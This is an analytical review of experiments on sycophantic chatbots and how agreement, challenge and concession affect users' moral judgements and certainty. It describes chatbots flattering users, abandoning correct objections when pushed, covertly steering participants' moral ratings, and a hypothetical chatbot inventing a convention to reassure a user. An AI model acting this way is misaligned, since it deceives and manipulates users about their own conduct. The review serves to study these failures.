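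Endorsement also affected what people wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis of these messages, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference. The manager's chat about her colleague's probation and her duty to her team would fit this pattern if the client came up only as someone who overreacts.

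Whether the reply was warm and informal or machine-like made no clear difference to either rating when the verdict was the same. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI also made no clear difference, even though they trusted it less and rated its quality lower than when they believed a person had written it. If people had mostly been deferring to the adviser, the source they trusted less should have influenced them less. They may instead have responded to the reasons in the reply, or simply to hearing that they had done nothing wrong.

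However, in the experiment with labels, endorsement had a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. The causation could run either way, since people may call an adviser objective because they liked its verdict.

### The comparison these experiments lack

None of the three experiments included a group that received no reply, so they can't show how much endorsement raised participants' ratings of themselves and how much criticism lowered them. In the live chat, the published gap between the two groups was 1.04 points. If participants would have rated themselves 5.2 without talking to anyone, the critical chatbot caused the whole gap. If they would have rated themselves 4.2, the endorsing chatbot did. Any rating in between would mean that both contributed.

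Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They explain that people tended to read neutral replies as quiet approval. That is a good reason not to treat a neutral chatbot as a baseline, but they could still have asked some participants to rate their conflict without seeing any reply.

It is also hard to say who was mistaken in the live chat. The researchers had the forum's verdict that the writer was wrong in the imagined conflicts, but only one person's account of the real conflicts discussed in the chat, and they had asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes situations. Some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. For them, being less willing to apologise could be an improvement, and a critical chatbot could have persuaded them to accept blame they did not deserve.

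The experiments show that endorsement and criticism lead people to judge their own conduct differently, but the ratings don't measure how certain people are of those judgements either.

### Effects on certainty

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, measured certainty directly and included a proper control group. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants. In the first, 1,083 Americans gave their opinion of gun control and said how certain they were of it, before and after a short chat with a chatbot. Some talked to GPT-4o with no special instructions, some to a version instructed to validate their view, and some to one instructed to question it. The control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. A second experiment repeated the design with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

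*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The questioning chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to people who had talked about pets, and also lowered certainty. These are small shifts on subjects people had presumably argued about for years. They also suggest that endorsement and criticism contribute roughly equally to the gap between an endorsing and a critical chatbot. If quarrels work the same way, Cheng and colleagues' participants moved up about half a point with endorsement and down about half a point with criticism, but nobody has checked this.

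Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the uninstructed chatbot did not make participants' views on gun control significantly more extreme. Other studies found ordinary GPT-4o to be sycophantic, so either it was not sycophantic about gun control or its sycophancy was too mild to affect people who already had a view.

To separate the effect of facts from that of validation, the third experiment had some chatbots offer facts about the issue and others only validate or disagree. People who spoke with a validating chatbot ended up with more extreme views than those who spoke with a disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots offered facts. The Bayesian account of selected evidence would predict this, since praise alone is not evidence about gun control. Validation mattered more for how much people enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot that dropped the compliments but kept choosing facts to suit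 the manager could therefore entrench her just as much, even if she enjoyed the conversation less.

In these experiments, sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. For the manager, this might matter more than a few points of certainty. If she comes away thinking she is unusually considerate, she has a general reason to trust how she handled the client, and she would still have that reason after learning that one of her facts was wrong.

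None of these topics was a dilemma about the participant's own choices. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, came closer by asking 31 people to talk through three moral dilemmas with AI. They compared a neutral AI with two forms of sycophancy: active, in which the AI agrees with the user, and passive, in which it merely withholds any challenge. Sycophantic replies made people more confident in their decisions but reduced open-minded thinking. Participants felt supported but found the conversations unproductive. The neutral replies were uncomfortable at first but led to more flexible thinking.

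This is the most direct evidence on moral deliberation, and it shows the pattern that entrenchment would produce, with confidence rising as the quality of thought falls. But 31 people are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, and a handful of unusual participants could have shaped the result. The passive form, in which a chatbot politely withholds its doubts, deserves a larger test because such a chatbot would pass many checks for flattery.

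Users' confidence may rise after a chat for reasons other than the chatbot's agreement. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Confidence rose by an average of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between versions, even though one put accuracy first and another was instructed to agree almost regardless of the facts. Putting a view into words may have been enough to make people surer of it, or they may have been surer simply because they had answered the question before. Without a no-chat group, the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Confidence did fall more often with the accuracy-first version, in 14% of discussions against 4% with the default version.

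### When sycophantic advice still helps

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), who also worked on the study of debaters, ran the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, most of them involving real money. Eight of the 30 had a moral or social side, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or whether to share a competition prize with the loser. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided without a chat or first talked with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

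The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning, and it was agreeable and flattering on all 30 tasks. Even so, the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. The effect did not differ significantly for the moral tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to move people's choices further apart.

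A likely explanation is that people have already thought of reasons for the view they lean towards. If five of the eight points raised in a chat support someone's view, she may already have known all five, while the three against it are new to her. But with the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of considerations favoured the user's leaning, and people's choices ended up about as far apart as if they had not chatted. The extra flattery seems to have cancelled the benefit of the information.

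The results on certainty are mixed. On tasks with no correct answer, people were 0.12 standard deviations surer that their final choice was the best one after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that people found the advice informative. That is reasonable, since people also made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer, and they were not significantly surer that their original leaning had been right. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further and reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. On moral tasks, nobody can check whether the added certainty was justified, and people's choices can move closer together without getting better.

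These results are more reassuring than Cheng and colleagues', perhaps because people had less at stake. Someone deciding how to split $3 has no past conduct to defend, whereas the manager has already sent the corrected forecast and faces an awkward phone call if she concludes that she was wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity or self-regard is involved. The two studies also made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot did better than no conversation, while Cheng and colleagues' endorsing chatbot did worse than a critic, so both results could hold for the same system.

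### Why users keep choosing agreement

Cheng and colleagues' participants rated endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and were 13% more willing to return to the adviser who wrote them. Each participant had seen only one kind of reply, so they may not have known what the other kind offered. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) let 500 people compare by having them talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI before choosing one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

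People also favour chatbots that share their politics, even for checking facts. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), 89% of liberals chose a left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose a right-leaning one. Three-quarters of moderates also chose the left-leaning chatbot, so shared politics was not the only reason for people's choices.

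Users often mistake agreement for fairness. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants described chatbots that had merely echoed them as "objective" or "honest", and Rathje and colleagues' participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People can detect sycophancy when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants in moral conversations gave highly sycophantic chatbots an average of 4.4 for uncritical agreement, compared with 2.4 for less sycophantic ones. But a user who believes she was right has no particular reason to ask whether the agreement was uncritical.

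Users return to a chatbot that agrees with them and rate its replies highly, so developers who train on those ratings or compete for those users have a reason to keep it agreeable. Anthropic's disempowerment study also found that, in real use, people gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before a model is released.

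Users' preferences do not seem to push chatbots towards ever more sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were no keener to use it again. Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions also earned no better ratings than the default. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models. All 54 favoured the user's side, but sycophancy did not increase significantly among models released since 2024. Companies may already have settled near the level of agreement that users like best.

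That level could still be too high for a person who is judging her own conduct, and a developer who lowers it may lose users. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version scored 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust, compared with 4.4 and 4.3 for the default, even though they told it to be respectful. Their experiment could not show whether users disliked being contradicted or disliked how the chatbot phrased its disagreement. But users may not need a chatbot to take their side in order to trust it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants gave a balanced chatbot an average trust rating of 5.5, compared with 5.2 for one that reinforced their opinion and 4.6 for one that opposed it.

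## What happens when chatbots challenge users

Making chatbots disagree with users may not remedy the overconfidence that agreement can cause. In 2026, Atamer, Pinto and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested both responses with 482 American adults and three dilemmas about how people should treat each other. Participants became more confident in their judgements when the AI agreed with them, but not significantly less confident when it disagreed. Disagreement also made the AI seem more machine-like.

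Disagreement may still have lowered confidence by an amount too small for the experiment to detect. But if it had no effect, that would be a problem even if nobody became surer after being contradicted. Suppose the manager is 60% certain that she was right to keep quiet, and expects a chatbot to be as likely to disagree as to agree. If agreement would raise her certainty to 70%, the martingale test requires disagreement to lower it to 50%. If disagreement instead leaves her at 60%, asking the chatbot raises her certainty to 65% on average.

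Disagreement should count for even more when it comes from a chatbot that usually agrees. If the chatbot agrees 80% of the time and its agreement raises her confidence to 65%, its disagreement should lower it to 40%. If she thinks a machine's opinion about her client is worth nothing, neither response should change her confidence.

### How people deflect an objection

*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) reviews several ways people hold on to a view when someone challenges it. One of the easiest is to dismiss the source, because that takes only a single judgement about who is speaking, while answering an argument requires thinking about its content. Michigan participants who found the disagreeing AI machine-like may have been dismissing the source, although a reply that disagrees may also just sound colder.

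Some people openly dismiss an AI's moral judgement. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) quotes a participant who disagreed with the model and supposed that it "has not been fully trained yet". Another thought AI was too undeveloped to trust on such questions. These doubts are reasonable, but they apply equally to a model that agrees with the user. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a chatbot challenged people's choices, and one participant found it strange that the chatbot questioned a decision not to vote. Others disliked its tone, and some went on to doubt its competence.

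A person can also accept an objection but decide that it matters less than they had thought. Fransen and colleagues describe a study of Bill Clinton's supporters during the Lewinsky affair. Strongly committed supporters responded to the news by giving less weight to a politician's honesty and morality and more to intelligence and leadership. They did this most when the information was hard to refute. Similarly, the manager may admit that she misled her client but decide that candour matters less in consulting than she used to think. A researcher who asked only about the forecast would record no change.

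### Weak objections as a vaccine

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that a weak attack on a belief can work like a vaccine, prompting people to build defences that later protect the belief from stronger attacks. He thought people need this most for truisms, such as the advice to brush one's teeth after every meal, because they have rarely heard anyone attack them and so have no practice in defending them.

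McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested two ways of preparing students for an attack on such truisms. Some students received extra reasons to believe the truism, while others received a few arguments against it with refutations. Among students with no preparation, the later attack cut average agreement from more than 12 to less than 7 on a 15-point scale. Extra supporting reasons hardly reduced this drop. Agreement among students who had seen the refuted objections still averaged about 10, and in a further experiment this protection extended to objections students had not seen before.

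John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation theory in 2010 and confirmed that hearing objections refuted protects a person's view better than hearing reasons that support it. The protection seemed to weaken after about two weeks. They found no clear sign that people who felt more threatened by the first attack were better protected, although McGuire had thought that feeling threatened motivated people to build defences.

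A chatbot's reply can accidentally have the structure of an inoculation. Suppose it tells the manager that some clients would want to hear about any error, but that hers clearly had no use for the figure. The reply briefly raises an objection and immediately refutes it. If her director later raises the same objection, she will have an answer ready and may feel that she has already considered the other side. The reply would also look more balanced than plain praise, so a simple test for flattery might miss it.

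Inoculation can protect false beliefs as well as true ones. If the client really had no use for the figure, the manager is right to stand firm when her director objects. But if the chatbot made that up to reassure her, she will be using it to reject a good objection.

### Growing surer by holding out

Tormala and Petty (2002) studied how resisting an attack on an opinion immediately affects certainty, whereas inoculation concerns whether the opinion survives the next attack. Students argued against a message that contradicted their opinion. They all read the same message, but the researchers told some that its arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Both groups kept their opinions, but only the students who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain, and their opinions also withstood a later attack better.

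This is partly reasonable, because if the best case against a view fails to move someone who has thought about it carefully, she has some reason to trust the view. But the inference fails when the arguments were not the best available, and people in these experiments judged a message's strength by the researchers' description of it rather than by the message itself. The manager could easily assume a chatbot's objection is the best one there is, because the chatbot seems to have read everything.

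How well people think they defended their view also matters. Tormala, Joshua Clarkson and Petty found in 2006 that people who resisted a message but thought they had done so poorly could become less certain and more open to a later message. So a challenge that changes nobody's mind can still help by making people more open to later arguments, if they notice that their answers were poor.

In these experiments people rebutted the message. They could instead have restated their own reasons, which psychologists call bolstering. For example, if the chatbot says that the client had a right to know, the manager could rebut it by saying that he never used the figure, or bolster her view by repeating that her colleague is on probation, which doesn't address the client's rights.

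*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer, 2023) compared two ways of resisting persuasion in a study of 241 students who favoured drug tests for people on welfare. The students read three arguments against the tests and were told that these were either the strongest or the weakest available. They then wrote down their thoughts and received fake computer feedback. Everyone scored 9 out of 10, but some were told that they had refuted the message and others that they had supported their own opinion.

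Students who believed they had refuted the strongest arguments had an average certainty of 7.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.1 for those who believed they had refuted the weakest. Students who thought they had supported their own opinion averaged about 6.6, whatever the researchers had said about the arguments. A second experiment, in which 287 students read about a proposed scheme of work for their university, found the same pattern with a smaller gap (6.9 compared with 6.4). Those who believed they had refuted strong arguments were also more willing to act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition.

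Blankenship and colleagues measured certainty only at the end and had no group whose views were not attacked, so refuting strong arguments may have raised certainty, or refuting weak ones may have lowered it. The computer's verdict was also invented, so the experiments compare people's beliefs about how they had defended their views rather than defences they had chosen. Someone who sets out to repeat her own reasons might persuade herself and become more certain, but these experiments could not detect that effect.

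McGuire's results suggest that weak attacks strengthen a view, and Tormala and Petty's suggest that strong ones do. These results are compatible because McGuire's attacks were weak in that people could see how to answer them, while Tormala and Petty's were strong in that people thought well of them. An objection that sounds strong but turns out to be easy to answer is therefore the most likely to entrench the manager.

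### A chatbot that objects and then concedes

A chatbot can produce that combination by raising a serious objection and dropping it as soon as the user replies. Suppose it tells the manager that clients have a right to know about errors in figures they may rely on. She replies that this client never reads early forecasts. The chatbot then calls this an excellent point and says her decision was sound in the circumstances.

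Inoculation theory predicts that she will resist the same objection better when a person raises it, even if she feels no surer that evening. Tormala and Petty's results predict that she will feel surer at once if the objection seemed strong, but not if it seemed flimsy. A failed challenge can also soften a view if the person suspects she answered it poorly. She might have suspected this, since she has no idea what the client reads, but the chatbot removed that doubt by conceding and calling her reply excellent, which works much like the fake score of 9 out of 10.

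Blankenship et al.'s results suggest that if she had only repeated that her colleague was on probation, and the chatbot had conceded anyway, her certainty would have depended less on how strong the objection had seemed. The chatbot would still have told her that her reasons were good enough, even though she had said nothing about the client.

A concession by the chatbot might also change how the manager behaves for the rest of the chat. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while either posing as a person or admitting that it was an AI. People who knew it was an AI argued back less, and were persuaded more, than those who thought it was a person. They seem to have thought arguing was pointless because they could not change its mind. When the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and the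 AI's advantage shrank. A chatbot that concedes once shows the manager that it can be persuaded, which may encourage her to produce more arguments for her side.

Tomaino's results support having a chatbot hold its position, because users may listen to objections from it that they would resist from a colleague. The results also suggest that a chatbot's challenge is less likely to provoke the kind of resistance that Tormala and Petty studied, since their participants were told to argue back.

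Chatbots concede when challenged, though how often varies widely. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that UNESCO and University College London challenged correct answers about climate change from 15 models. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly after the first objection. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another study, which repeatedly presented seven models with the same false claim. The models affirmed it in only 0.08 to 12.3% of their responses, though some accepted it in one reply and rejected it in the next. Both studies used factual questions. On a moral question, a model has no settled answer to rely on, so I expect it to concede at least as easily.

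The chatbot is sometimes right to concede. If the manager has an email in which the client says he deleted the forecast without reading it, the chatbot should drop or weaken its objection. But its concession is evidence that her reply was good only if the chatbot would have rejected a worse one. She can test this by sending a reply she knows is bad, such as that all consultants hide their mistakes, and seeing whether the chatbot concedes again.

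### The backfire effect

Many people have concluded that challenging someone's beliefs is useless or harmful because of the backfire effect, the claim that correcting a belief can strengthen it. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported the best-known case in 2010. They gave people mock news articles, some of which corrected the suggestion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the American invasion of 2003. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had had these weapons.

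Later studies mostly failed to find the backfire effect. In 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter published five experiments that tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose issues on which people seemed likely to resist correction, but none of the corrections backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, even when these were awkward for their own side.

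Reviewers have also tried to explain why some experiments found the effect and others did not. Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer argued in 2020 that unreliable questions may explain many of the reported cases. If people's answers to a question fluctuate, some will move away from a correction by chance, and a researcher who looks at enough small groups will find one in which the correction seems to have backfired. Nyhan himself concluded in 2021 that backfire is rare and does not explain why false political beliefs last. Corrections usually work, but their effect fades, and people keep hearing the false claim from politicians and the media.

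Most of this research concerns facts, and a person can accept a fact without changing her moral view. In a study by Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood, Donald Trump's supporters believed his claims less after reading corrections, but their opinion of him hardly changed. The manager could likewise accept that her client lost money and still think she was right to keep quiet.

Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock came closer to moral questions in 2020, with three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. They gave people evidence for or against a policy and found almost no backlash among those whose views it contradicted. People on both sides tended to move in the direction of the evidence. An influential 1979 study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had suggested the reverse. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same mixed evidence,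 and both groups reported that it had strengthened their views. But the 1979 study relied on people's own judgments of how much their views had changed, which may be inaccurate. Guess and Coppock instead assigned people at random to receive different evidence and compared the groups.

Experiments have found that chatbots can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, so users do not always become more convinced of their views when an AI contradicts them.

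### No change, more certainty or a move away

A challenge that fails to persuade someone can leave her holding the same view as firmly as before, holding it more firmly, or holding a more extreme version that is further from the challenger's position. Writers on backfire often don't distinguish these outcomes, and neither do some studies of chatbots.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a backfire effect with a chatbot. In the study, 336 Americans rated on an eight-point scale how far the country should raise or cut defence spending, then rated it again after talking to a chatbot that argued for more spending, argued for less or stayed neutral. Wise and colleagues concluded that a third of conservatives reinforced their original position in response to the chatbot that argued for cuts, as did over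 half of liberals in response to the one that argued for more spending.

| Participants and chatbot | Raised their rating | No change | Lowered their rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 conservatives, chatbot for cuts | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| 35 conservatives, neutral chatbot | 26% | 57% | 17% |
| 62 liberals, chatbot for more spending | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| 68 liberals, neutral chatbot | 13% | 74% | 13% |

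The "over half of liberals" are the 52% who did not change their rating. Many of them argued fiercely, and one told the chatbot in capitals that it was totally wrong. But only 11% of liberals moved away from the chatbot's position, slightly fewer than the 13% who moved in that direction after a neutral chat. 37% moved towards the chatbot's position, almost three times as many as after a neutral chat.

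Among the conservatives, 34% moved away from the chatbot that argued for cuts, which looks more like backfire, but 26% moved the same way after a neutral chat, a difference of three people. The paper's description of these conservatives is also confusing, because it says two-thirds of them chose a lower figure while asking for more money for things such as infrastructure. On average, ratings fell slightly more with the chatbot that argued for cuts than with the neutral one, but this difference was not significant either.

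Some of the liberals who kept their rating may still have become surer of it. The participant who had shouted at the chatbot wrote afterwards that the discussion had "crystalized" their thinking, which sounds like greater certainty. But Wise and colleagues did not measure certainty, so this is only an anecdote. Anyone already at the bottom of the scale also could not give a lower rating.

Other experiments found that a challenge can change people's minds. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Among those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their stance, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot gave both sides and 33% of those whose chatbot always agreed with them. The difference between 59% and 33% was not statistically significant. Participants trusted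 the disagreeing chatbot less, but often described it as a strong reasoner. People who changed their minds after hearing only agreement probably didn't hold their views firmly, so the result may not extend to moral convictions.

Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots that questioned users' views made them less certain about gun control, whereas the Michigan experiment found no significant fall in certainty. The two results may be compatible, because Rathje's experiment had more than twice as many participants, and a difference of a few points is easy to miss in a smaller sample. Opposite reactions could also have cancelled out in the Michigan average. If a third of people became more certain when the AI disagreed, a third became less certain by a similar amount, and the rest didn't change, the average would hardly move.

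In Naveed and Fain's experiment, participants' confidence rose about as much with the agreeable chatbots as with the one that put accuracy first, so being challenged probably did not cause the rise. The chatbots may have differed in how often confidence fell, but the evidence for this weakened when Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of tests they ran.

The chatbot experiments give good evidence that many people do not change their view when challenged, and some evidence that a challenge can persuade people or make them less certain. They have not shown that a challenge drives people further from the opposing view. A challenge might still make people more certain of their own view. The older experiments give reason to expect this when a person thinks she has beaten a strong argument, and the designers of CONSIDER worry about a similar effect, which they call the "entrenchment paradox".

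What people write during a chat may be a better guide than their ratings. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about people's preference for agreeable AI, describes an experiment in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, fuller answers than those whose chatbot validated them. The researchers, Hall and Hart, took this as a sign of deeper thinking, but people could also have been defending themselves at length. Finding out would require reading the answers to see whether the extra sentences dealt with the chatbot's objection or just added reasons for the view the person already held.

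## Whether changed moral judgements last and can be corrected

People may hold on to reasons they have written out even after the information that prompted them is discredited. Psychologists demonstrated belief perseverance, in which people keep a belief after its evidence has been discredited, by deceiving people and then telling them so.

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with 204 school and university students. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers told them they had done well or badly. The researchers then explained that they had fixed these results in advance. Participants understood and accepted this, but those told they had done well still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better next time, than those told they had done badly. Observers who had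 watched the task and overheard the explanation misjudged the participants in the same way. A fuller debriefing, which also described how false impressions survive, mostly removed participants' mistaken views of themselves.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, found the same thing with beliefs about the world. Stanford students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, and saw each man's answers to a test of risk taking. For half the students the successful firefighter took risks, and for the other half he was cautious. In the first experiment everyone wrote a page explaining the relationship between risk taking and success. Most of them then learned that the researchers had made up the information and did not know the true relationship.

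The students then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on new questions. Among those who knew about the deception, students who had read about the successful risk-taker expected good firefighters to choose the risky option 32 percentage points more often than bad ones. Students who had read about the successful cautious firefighter expected good firefighters to choose it 6 points less often than bad ones. Admitting the deception weakened these beliefs only slightly, and the drop could have been due to chance.

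A second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether writing an explanation mattered. Among students who were not told of the deception, the two groups' estimates were 81 points apart. The gap was 36 points among students who learned of the deception without having written anything, and 68 points among those who had first written an explanation. Each group had only ten students, and the effect of writing was not clear on one of the three measures taken alone, but the combined result was statistically significant.

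Anderson and colleagues think that an explanation lasts because, although people construct it to fit the evidence, it does not depend on the evidence afterwards. For example, a student might write that a cautious firefighter stands by while people burn. That explanation sounds just as plausible after she learns that the two firefighters she read about never existed. In the first experiment, beliefs survived best among students who had written a general principle of this kind instead of restating the two cases, though the second experiment did not clearly replicate this result. One student warned the researchers that it would be "impossible to convince anybody" of the opposite relationship, although other students in the experiment already believed it.

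Keeping such a belief is sometimes reasonable, since an invented case can draw someone's attention to a real cause. But the researchers produced opposite beliefs equally easily, and these cannot both be right. A student who had explained why risk-taking helps had not also written the equally good explanation of why it harms.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells the manager that consultants have a convention of not reporting errors they have already corrected. She replies that this makes sense, because clients would otherwise receive so many trivial notices that they would stop reading them. A month later her director tells her there is no such convention. Her explanation still sounds sensible, so she may accept the correction but go on believing that corrected errors need not be reported. If the chatbot had invented a convention of reporting every error, she could have explained that too, by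 saying that nobody trusts a firm that edits its figures quietly. The firefighter experiments predict that she will be harder to correct than a user who accepted the chatbot's claim without explaining it.

This prediction is harder to apply to moral views, because the explanation might be a good argument. If clients do ignore frequent notices, that is a reason to stay silent whether or not the convention exists. Her mistake would be to treat the one explanation she happened to write as if she had compared it with others.

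Admitting a deception can also be an effective way to correct the beliefs it caused. In *Debriefing works*, people who had read invented news stories and then received a detailed debriefing believed the stories less a week later. They found them less believable than new invented stories. A news story describes a particular event, so little remains to believe once someone has refuted it. But the general claim about firefighters could still be true without the two cases, as most moral principles could be without the examples used to support them.

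### Ratings that stayed changed for two weeks

Belief perseverance matters only if a chatbot's influence lasts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues tested this with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After each rating, they spoke to a chatbot for five minutes, and it replied in text. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and steered the participant without saying so. For the other four, it made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated it a third time two weeks later.

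The first rating determined which way the chatbot steered. Above 5 it argued for leniency, and below 5 it argued for severity.

| Rounds | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards severity (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Steered towards leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Steering had a modest overall effect on these ratings straight after the chat, but Teng and colleagues detected no overall effect two weeks later. However, people steered towards severity recommended more punishment at the follow-up than they had at the start.

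The steady ratings of immorality are weaker evidence of lasting influence than they appear, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Ordinary fluctuation alone moves high and low ratings that way (regression to the mean). The small-talk rounds in the table do not rule this out, because they mixed high and low first ratings, so falls in the high ones and rises in the low ones would cancel out in the average.

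Teng and colleagues' overall persuasion score has the same weakness. In the steered rounds, a move towards the middle counted as positive from either side. In the small-talk rounds, a rise counted as positive and a fall as negative, so a general drift towards the middle would raise the steered score but largely cancel out in the small-talk score.

Teng and colleagues addressed this in a supplementary analysis by splitting the small-talk ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Immediately after the chat, the steered ratings had changed significantly, but neither group of small-talk ratings had. The chatbot therefore did influence people at first, unless discussing the act with anyone for five minutes would have had the same effect.

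The two-week results are less clear. High ratings from the small-talk rounds had fallen significantly, although no chatbot had argued against them, and low ones had risen a little. Teng and colleagues take this as support for lasting persuasion, because the steered ratings held steady over the same period. But if the unsteered ratings were drifting towards the middle, where the steered ones already were, the difference between them was shrinking. Teng and colleagues do not report the comparison needed to settle this, between the total change from first rating to last in steered rounds and the same change in small-talk rounds that began at the same level.

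Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 between moral ratings a week apart, which implies that a rating would drift roughly a third of the way towards the average. The average first rating in Hong Kong was about 6.1, so with no chatbot involved, a rating of 7.5 would drift to about 7.0 and a rating of 3.2 to about 4.2. The steered ratings ended at 6.8 and 4.7, so the lasting effect would be about 0.2 points towards leniency and 0.5 towards severity, much less than the table suggests. The correlation comes from different dilemmas and a different scale, so this estimate shows only that drift could account for most of the change.

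A chatbot that agreed with people would push most of their ratings away from the middle, so drift back toward the middle would reduce its effect. If the ratings were still more extreme two weeks later, that would be much stronger evidence of lasting influence. Testing such a chatbot would also be closer to the manager's case, because her chatbot pushed her further in the direction she was already leaning.

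Participants found the steering chatbot about as convincing and likeable as the one that made small talk about pets. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the steering. They may be right, but it is odd to compare how convincing the two chatbots were when one was only making small talk.

### Following advice without needing its reasons

People who don't know that advice has influenced them have no reason to reconsider when the adviser turns out to be unreliable. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found signs of this soon after ChatGPT's release. They asked it several times whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They then showed American participants one of these answers each before asking them to judge a trolley dilemma. When the dilemma involved pushing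 a stranger off a bridge, 63% approved after reading advice in favour and 25% after reading advice against.

Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made also differed according to the advice they had read. If people had been able to set the advice aside, that difference should have disappeared.

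The size of the effect is less certain, because Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. People who ignored the advice were probably more likely to forget it, so the remaining participants may have been unusually easy to influence. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did, but that some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions.

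Landes and colleagues studied whether people follow such advice because its reasons convince them or because they defer. They used everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that a stranger online will pay $300.

In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice that favoured either the selfish or the altruistic option. ChatGPT wrote all of the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Answers were about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. The supposed author made no clear difference to the answers, even though participants thought the philosopher more reliable than the chatbot.

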